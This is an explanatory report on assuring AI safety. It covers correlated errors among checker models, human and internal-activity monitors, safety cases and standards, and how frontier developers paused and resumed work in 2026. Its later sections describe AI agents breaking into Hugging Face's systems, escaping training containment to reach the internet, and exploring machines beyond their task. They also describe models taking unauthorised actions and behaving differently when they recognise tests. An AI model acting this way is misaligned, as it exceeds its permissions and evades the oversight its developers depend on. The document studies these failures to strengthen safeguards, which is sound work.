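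The students had not copied each other, yet some made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. They caution that their result comes from one small program and does not mean that multiple versions never help.

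Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

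Voting still gave a useful threefold improvement. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But if the failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once. The improvement is also relative to an average program, and a developer who knew which programs were best could have used one of those alone.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

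Companies that cannot build a simple guard often have a second language model check the first. This works only if the second model tends to be right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

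A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which model is right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

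k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time.

The items were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" are debatable. People also disagreed on these items, but their answers were more independent, at between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure. Forecasting shows a similar difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

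Using a checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers called probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose slightly.

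This follows from the formula for two barriers. When each model is often wrong, both will accept many of the same false claims even if their errors are independent, so making the checker more accurate can help more than making it more different from the model it checks. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for both accuracy and difference, and want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. At the factory's much lower failure rates, shared causes account for nearly all the danger, so difference matters more. None of these experiments measured errors that rare.

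### People as a safeguard

Human supervision is attractive when engineers cannot build a guard, because a person can notice problems that nobody specified in advance. But people fail to act about one time in ten, according to HSE's typical figure. Supervision is also impractical when an AI acts faster than anyone can follow, or when the supervisor cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

When an AI has a good record, a person supervising it can come to trust it too much and become more likely to miss its mistakes. The Uber car had a safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. The studies of Volvo drivers showed a milder form of over-trust.

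A supervisor who relaxes can cancel out most of the benefit of a better AI system. If developers make the AI ten times more reliable, but its supervisor catches one error in ten instead of nine in ten, 90% as many errors get through as before.

Automatic monitors can direct a supervisor's attention, but false alarms limit how much they help. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. The supervisor receives about 10,000 alarms, of which only about one in 112 is real. Dismissing every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time, so a supervisor could naturally stop looking carefully. A company that counts on its supervisors should measure how many errors they catch, for example by planting some, and should keep measuring after the supervisors have got used to the work.

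### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but calls the effectiveness and limits of many techniques "poorly understood". Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this text is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

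Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. These might catch intentions that the model never puts into words, but reading internal activity doesn't make a checker independent. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, probes accepted fewer false claims than the models' written answers did because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

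Anthropic already uses production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, its interpretability team judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

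## Building a safety case and meeting published standards

The factory now has test results for its camera system, failure data for a second barrier and a list of conditions in which both should work. Engineers still have to show that this evidence, taken together, means the robot arm is safe, and they do this in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular surroundings.

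Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Other industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators used to tell companies which precautions to take, but with safety cases the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that its own precautions achieve it. This suits technologies that change faster than regulators can rewrite the rules, which is one reason people want to use it for AI.

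### The factory's safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as consisting of claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence comes from observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, and why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

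Suppose the factory has replaced its light curtain with a pressure-sensitive floor mat, which smoke cannot affect. The top claim is that the arm will injure someone no more than once in 100,000 years in the stated conditions. The owners' first draft supports this claim with three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera system fails to stop the arm on no more than 2 approaches in 100,000 | 150,000 staged approaches without a miss, in the same mix as six months of recordings from the factory floor |
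| When the camera system misses someone, the mat fails no more than once in 1,000 times | 3,000 steps onto the mat without a failure, staged in the conditions in which the camera does worst |
| The arm runs only in the conditions of the test | A sensor that stops the arm if the overhead lights fail, the lens-cleaning log and the fence |

The argument for the top claim is mostly the arithmetic used to set the camera system's target. Together, the two failure rates allow one injury in 100,000 years. The third sub-claim is needed because these rates apply only under the test conditions.

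The draft also lists its assumptions: people approach the arm no more than 5,000 times a year, one missed stop in ten injures someone, the supplier has not changed the network since the test, and the people who scored the recordings caught every miss. The one-in-ten figure is still a guess.

A reviewer now looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. She finds three.

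1. The next order of work jackets may have hoods, and nobody wore a hood in the test. The owners answer with a rule that nobody may order new clothing until the network has passed a test with it.
2. The night cleaner sometimes crawls under the arm. The network is worse at detecting people near the floor, and crawling spreads his weight, so the mat may miss him too. The owners give him a padlock for the arm's power switch, and he keeps the key while he works.
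3. The camera system and the mat stop the arm with the same brake. If the brake fails, neither barrier works.

The third defeater shows that the owners' calculation wrongly counted the brake as part of the camera system. A brake that fails once in 1,000 years would by itself cause an injury about once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the limit allows. The 150,000 approaches would probably not have revealed this, because such a brake has about a 97% chance of completing them without failing.

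The owners fit a second brake, and the arm checks both at every stop. If the two fail together a hundredth as often as one fails alone, the arm loses all braking once in 100,000 years and injures someone this way once in a million years. That uses a tenth of the limit, so the camera system can miss only 1.8 in 100,000 approaches, and its test grows to about 167,000 approaches. The case also needs a fourth sub-claim, about the brakes, with its own evidence.

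### How cases go wrong

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Habli and colleagues cite the Nimrod as an example of how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

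Researchers have the same worry about AI. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of the design. This is a fair answer when engineers can still change the design in response, but it doesn't help much if a company writes the case in the last fortnight before a release.

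Safety cases also go wrong when the evidence does not bear on the claim. A reviewer can check this by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A camera system that misses 2 approaches in 10 million has a 97% chance of getting through 150,000 without a miss, while one that misses 2 in 100,000 has a 5% chance. A test of that length with no misses is therefore almost 20 times as likely with the better system. Suppose the supplier also offers a letter from another factory, which has used the system for two years and 10,000 approaches without a miss. The better system would almost certainly produce that record, but the worse one would also produce it 82% of the time. The letter is therefore very weak evidence, even though it may reassure reviewers more than anything else in the file.

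Some safety cases include no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack is backed only by evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A reader of such a case cannot tell why anyone thought the evidence was enough.

Unstated assumptions are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to criticise. One way to find them is to suppose that every sub-claim is true and look for a way the top claim could still be false, which is how the reviewer found the shared brake. She can also start from the evidence and ask what else could have produced it. A test without misses might mean that the network is good, that the testers always walked the same way, or that the person scoring the recordings stopped paying attention. A reviewer does this work better when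 she does not depend on the project's success.

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who develop methods for writing them, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence. They say industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, without conclusive proof that it works. Proof would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare, and industries that adopted safety cases after a disaster usually made other changes at the same time, which could also explain a later fall in accidents. Commercial aviation reached its very low accident rate mainly through prescribed development processes, which suggests that safety cases are not the only route to safety. The best argument for them at present is that they can catch mistakes like the one about the brake.

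### Confidence and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby call their version of the method Assurance 2.0. They want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. Each step of the argument should rest on an established theory, and critics should test the case by arguing against it.

The factory's safety case uses the zero-failure rule to infer a miss rate from approaches with no misses. That rule's conditions are well known, so a reviewer knows to ask whether the approaches were independent. No comparable theory supports the step from "the cleaner has a padlock" to "the cleaner uses the padlock", so a reviewer should spend more time on it, even though it looks simpler.

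The defeaters stay in the case along with their answers, so later reviewers can see which doubts someone has already considered. Answers can have defeaters of their own. For example, the cleaner may leave the padlock in his locker when he is in a hurry, and the owners might respond by fitting a switch that keeps the gate locked until the power is off. This can't go on forever, so some doubts will remain, and somebody has to judge whether they are small enough to accept.

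The risk of error grows with the number of sub-claims. If each of the factory's four sub-claims rests on a method that gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, at least one could be wrong up to 20% of the time. To keep the total at 5%, each method may be wrong only 1.25% of the time. The camera test then grows again, from 167,000 approaches to about 243,000. A long case isn't necessarily convincing, because one with 40 sub-claims would need far stronger evidence for each.

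A good argument can also shorten the testing, because it can justify the initial belief that conservative Bayesian inference requires. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that for an aircraft system with strong conventional assurance, n hours without a failure justify confidence in about another 10n failure-free hours. Without that assurance, the same record gives only an even chance of another n.

A new airliner doesn't need a billion hours' worth of confidence on its first day either. If the few aircraft in service will fly 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin with, and the first year's flying then provides evidence for the second year's. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with AI components may not be able to use this shortcut, because traditional assurance depends on reasons that engineers can state and check. Engineers can't give such reasons for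 the factory's network, so its owners have to run the full test.

### AMLAS for a single learned component

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a network that finds stop signs for a driverless car. Each of the six stages has a template for its part of the argument.

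1. **Scope.** The team decides how many stop signs the car may miss, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver, and works out what this requires of the network. In the example, the network has to detect a sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. It may report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
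2. **Requirements.** The team translates these needs into measures that machine learning developers use. Here it requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones. The network has to reach that score in stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and with signs that are damaged or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** The images must be relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones.
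4. **Training.** The team trains many candidate networks and keeps a log of every choice and the reason for it. From the candidates that meet the requirements, it picks the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms.
5. **Verification.** Testers use images that played no part in development, including especially hard ones, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. For some limited claims they can use mathematical proof. They might prove that fog below a certain level cannot change the network's answer on any image in the test set.
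6. **Deployment.** The team shows that the network still meets its safety requirements as part of the real vehicle.

The team often has to return to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the network fails in fog, for example, the team may have to collect more foggy images and retrain it.

AMLAS is most useful for recording decisions that developers would otherwise forget. The training log, for example, can help show that they did everything reasonably practicable.

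The team in the example has to apply the 95% figure to each sign separately, as with Pai's sign detector, instead of averaging it over all frames. The listed conditions can combine in up to 1,728 ways, and showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each combination would take more than five million images, even if the network made no mistakes. The verification set contains an unusual share of hard cases, so it can be used to find faults but cannot show how often the network fails on the road.

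Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use, and exclude large language models from its main concern.

### The BIG argument for whole systems

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, also from York, covers the whole safety case. Habli and colleagues use it to link four arguments.

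The top argument is ethical and concerns who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. Its template includes a claim that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit. In the factory, the owners gain uninterrupted production while the night cleaner gains very little, so the owners would have to explain why his share of the risk is fair. Their explanation is worth writing down, although no test will settle whether his share is fair.

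Below it, a system argument covers the equipment, the people and the surroundings. Engineers have to show that the system is safe in its operating conditions and that it stays safe when it leaves them. The factory's light sensor, for example, stops the arm when the lights fail. Engineers also need to know how people actually work. Habli and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to give the drug first and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the rule but could delay urgent treatment.

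In another of their examples, a satellite uses a neural network to detect wildfires and alert the emergency services. Under the resulting requirements, it must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. These requirements combine a fixed limit with a comparison, and cover both missed fires and false alarms.

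The remaining two arguments concern the AI model itself. Engineers can use AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose, while the evidence for a general-purpose model comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, audits and red-teaming. Habli and colleagues caution that statements about a model's capabilities often contain hidden claims about society. For example, a model that helps a non-expert develop a biological threat causes harm only if somebody wants to do this and can get the materials. They want developers to separate claims about the model from claims about society, because the two need different precautions, such as filtering the model's answers and checking who buys pathogens.

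### What published standards ask for

Standards for critical software are hard to apply to machine learning, and adding new chapters would not be enough to fix this. Bloomfield and Rushby, following a proposal for certifying American civil aircraft, describe three things that engineers have to show: the specification captures what the system needs to do, the program matches the specification, and anything in the program that does not come from the requirements is harmless. With a neural network, the training examples take the place of the specification, and the network matches them only most of the time. Nobody can trace its millions of numbers back to particular requirements, so there is no sensible way to do the last check.

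The treatment of AI in IEC 61508, the general standard behind the safety integrity levels (SILs), is changing. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and advises against that use at SIL 2 and above. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition applies directly to "class I" AI, and to class II AI only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

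The classes appear in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards do not fully cover class II, but other methods can fill the gap. Nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong in class I, while the factory's network would be in class II at best.

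TS 22440 is therefore the document that matters most to the factory, and its publication is still uncertain. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part that sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains worked examples. IEC registered the final draft of one part of the new IEC 61508 in May, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

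Road vehicles have several standards because a car can be dangerous without being broken. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers cases in which the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, as may happen when a network fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. It also calls for manufacturers to search for dangerous situations that they don't yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI, and the draft from ISO includes a chapter on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and lists the subjects it must address, but does not set a pass mark.

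In aviation, the European regulator EASA has written guidance on what it calls learning assurance, which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished model. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers have to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not set a minimum.

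| Document | How far it accepts machine learning | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Draft third edition accepts class I, and class II with extra requirements | 2010 edition current; third expected in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes classes and methods, sets no requirements | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Sets requirements for AI in and around safety functions | Third part at committee draft in April 2026 |
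| ISO 26262 | Has no methods specific to machine learning | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Covers poor performance, including that of learned components | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Deals specifically with AI in vehicles | 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Accepts it if the safety case covers it | First edition, 2020 |
| EASA guidance | Covers AI that assists or works with a human | Second issue, 2024; formal proposal, November 2025 |
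| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Covers models trained before use, not ones that learn in flight | Joint project since 2019 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accepts it, with general duties and no numerical limit | In force since 2024; duties for AI in products such as machines start in August 2027 at the earliest |

No finished standard yet explains how to show that the factory's network is reliable enough. For now, the factory is in the strongest position if it relies on conventional parts wherever it can. Inspectors already know how to apply the rules for the mat and the brakes, and using those parts gives the network a much easier target to meet.

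### When nobody can draw the boundary

All of these methods assume that engineers can say what the system is, where it will operate and what people intend it to do. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that anyone can do this for highly capable AI. Long is a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community and knows the methods well. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises "thorny scientific problems" that belong to agent foundations, a field that studies what goals, agents and their boundaries are.

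Engineers first draw a boundary around the parts of the world that belong to the system, usually the parts they control. Long explains that a boundary that is too small leaves some risks out of the case, while one too large makes the engineers answer for risks they can do nothing about. The factory's boundary is easy to draw because the arm cannot acquire new parts, but an AI agent can write programs, start other agents and send messages. In the Hugging Face break-in, a boundary around one OpenAI agent and its test environment would have left out the agents' message board and the target.

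Operating conditions are also hard to control for a general-purpose agent. A factory can keep its lights on, but an agent's operating conditions include any web page it may read, and its own actions change some of them. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, being tested is itself an operating condition, and test results cannot show how the model behaves outside tests.

Long also points out that safety engineers usually assess a system under its intended use and leave deliberate attacks to others. This works for a simple product like a floor mat, but some AI models look for ways around a restriction in order to finish a task, which makes the attacker part of the system. As Byrnes argued, no one can fully specify the intended behaviour of an AI with a task as open as running a company.

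Other industries have a scientific foundation that AI lacks. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* gives the example of nuclear power, where the American regulator requires new reactor designs to have a calculated frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can calculate that figure by modelling the plant and tracing sequences of events that could lead to damage, because the physics is mature. Nobody knows how to list the equivalent events for an advanced AI system, let alone assign probabilities to them.

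Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, are more hopeful. They think established methods can carry over to frontier AI, and that the problem is how AI researchers have used them. Many published outlines base the claim that a model is safe to release on finding nothing wrong in tests at the end of development. They say an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. They want safety cases to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. This would produce better evidence about decisions such as what to leave out of the training data, but it would not establish where an agent's boundary lies.

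Supporters of safety cases can reply that writing one at least makes such gaps visible. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him confront problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Similarly, a developer who has to state the system's operating conditions, and can honestly write only "anything on the internet", learns that the case may be weak.

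This reply justifies writing the case, but it doesn't answer Long's objection, because labelling a gap doesn't fill it. Authors can also label only the gaps they notice. The factory's owners believed their first draft was complete until someone else asked about the brake. A developer could likewise draw the boundary around the model alone, leave out the other agents it will work with, and submit a case with every line filled in.

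## Making the decision at frontier AI developers

Once engineers have written a safety case, somebody has to accept or reject it. In the factory, the plant manager could decide, advised by the reviewer who found the shared brake, and an outside inspector could overrule them both. The companies that train the most capable AI models mostly approve their own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that US government review of new models was still voluntary in August 2026 and that the government had not published the details.

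These companies also have to decide earlier than the factory does. A frontier model may run code and use tools during training, so it can do damage before anybody has considered releasing it. A person detector can't hurt anyone while its supplier is training it.

### Approving a training run

In its guidelines for this decision, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

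卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in more detail. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The training team writes the safety case. It has to explain how the training discourages misbehaviour, how the computing environment contains the model, and how monitors would catch the kinds of misbehaviour already known. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts to them, and keeps records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter.
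2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.
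5. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause with experiments such as repeating part of the training with one ingredient removed. OpenAI tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publishes its findings and planned improvements when the investigation ends.

OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice when it published them and expected to revise them.

The dissenting report is the most promising part, because it gives someone the job the factory's reviewer did when she found the brake. But the leaders hold the vetoes, so a dissenter unconvinced by the training team's response has to persuade a leader.

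Three vetoes also give less protection than they appear to. If each leader independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they will tend to miss the same flaws, much as panels of language models do.

The head of research also has an interest in the run going ahead. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's answer is to hold the leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to count both in their performance reviews. This should make them more careful, but a weak safety case often leads to no incident, so the reviews need to assess the quality of the case as well as what happened afterwards.

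IT之家 also mentions that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has produced or graded, a precaution that has no equivalent in the factory. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models, so without tracing, a company could stop a bad run and still pass its faults on to the next model.

### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends the procedure beyond training. A model goes through three stages, and both the model and its safeguards need a safety review before it moves to the next stage. A 2026 Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, describes what OpenAI relies on at each stage.

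| Stage | Who uses the model, and how | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work | The model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | The model's alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

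OpenAI says it cannot yet rely solely on alignment (how well the model behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it keeps the model away from the internet and monitors everything it does.

Risk changes most when the model is deployed internally, because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and source code, and some of the systems it runs on. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions, replays past coding sessions to see how it would have acted, and checks how easy it is to monitor.

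Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. Starting with internal use makes sense because OpenAI can watch its staff more closely than it can watch the public.

An internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety and security committee on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation rank above the people who run these reviews. The group may examine decisions at any stage, and the committee oversees them. The committee also has legal obligations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about these kinds of decisions. It argues that the non-profit must therefore answer for how the company handled its incidents in 2026.

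### What stopped work in 2026, and what restarted it

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, which gives outsiders a rare chance to see what a developer accepts as evidence for going on.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case. Staff had limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and it misbehaved in ways that none of OpenAI's tests had covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that checks a whole session at once.

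To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that something it had been using was gone and began exploring other running machines in the same user's area. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work on known failures. But access had ended because of failures nobody had known about, and replaying old sessions cannot show how many unknown failures remain. OpenAI restored only limited access, which fits the evidence.

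The next decision concerned Astra, before its release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

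OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that the model was above the threshold, and it did not wait for proof. This is a good rule, and mature industries follow it too.

OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and OpenAI had immediately paused some research computing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

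The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put its new requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence included Astra's refusal of 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also never attacked the targets OpenAI had planted near its hardest hacking tasks, which Sol often attacked.

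These results show that Astra did better than Sol, the system it replaced, but they come without a pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 85% would have delayed the release or 95% would have brought it forward. Refusals are also only one layer of protection, and OpenAI adds filters and monitors for requests that the model does not refuse.

The third case tested the safeguards themselves. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet, which its task did not allow. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. Under the August rules, the on-call teams were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The run should therefore have stopped within about 45 minutes, but it continued for about two and a half hours.

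罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary for the Beijing News, explains that the automatic stop did not work as planned and that staff were confused about whether to pause. Another monitor, meant to detect this kind of connection, did not cover the environment involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* called the incident a kill switch failure. OpenAI had the right rule and a working alarm, but apparently had not made sure the alarm would lead to a stop.

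OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It identified the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. It also built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that the cutoff works on the servers that run the model, so researchers do not each have to write a stop function. If the Control Room fails, the frontier models' output stops too.

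According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models found weaknesses. This is better evidence than the tests for Astra's release, because whether a model can reach the internet has a clear answer and the attackers were capable of exposing failures. However, it applies only to containment, not to how a model behaves once staff or customers have access to it.

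OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but was too inclined to take unauthorised actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a procedure that never rejects anything would deserve little trust, but outsiders do not know what standard the model failed to meet.

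### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, comes closest to stating a limit on acceptable risk. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be from attacks with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment", based on all the evidence, about whether a model has reached a new tier.

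The 50-death threshold in OpenAI's framework sets how severe an incident must be for the framework to apply, but not how likely such an incident may be. A refinery that tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills one person would have to keep the chance of one that kills 50 to 1 in 500,000 just to hold the expected number of deaths constant. Readers can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI would accept 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 500.

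*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out every release, because no test can show that a risk is zero. The framework's less strict position, that some residual risk is acceptable, is more realistic.

Other developers also describe risk in words rather than numbers. In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions to be very low but not completely negligible. METR, an external reviewer, agreed with the overall judgement but not with all of the reasoning. "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, so experts who agree on the phrase may still disagree about the probability.

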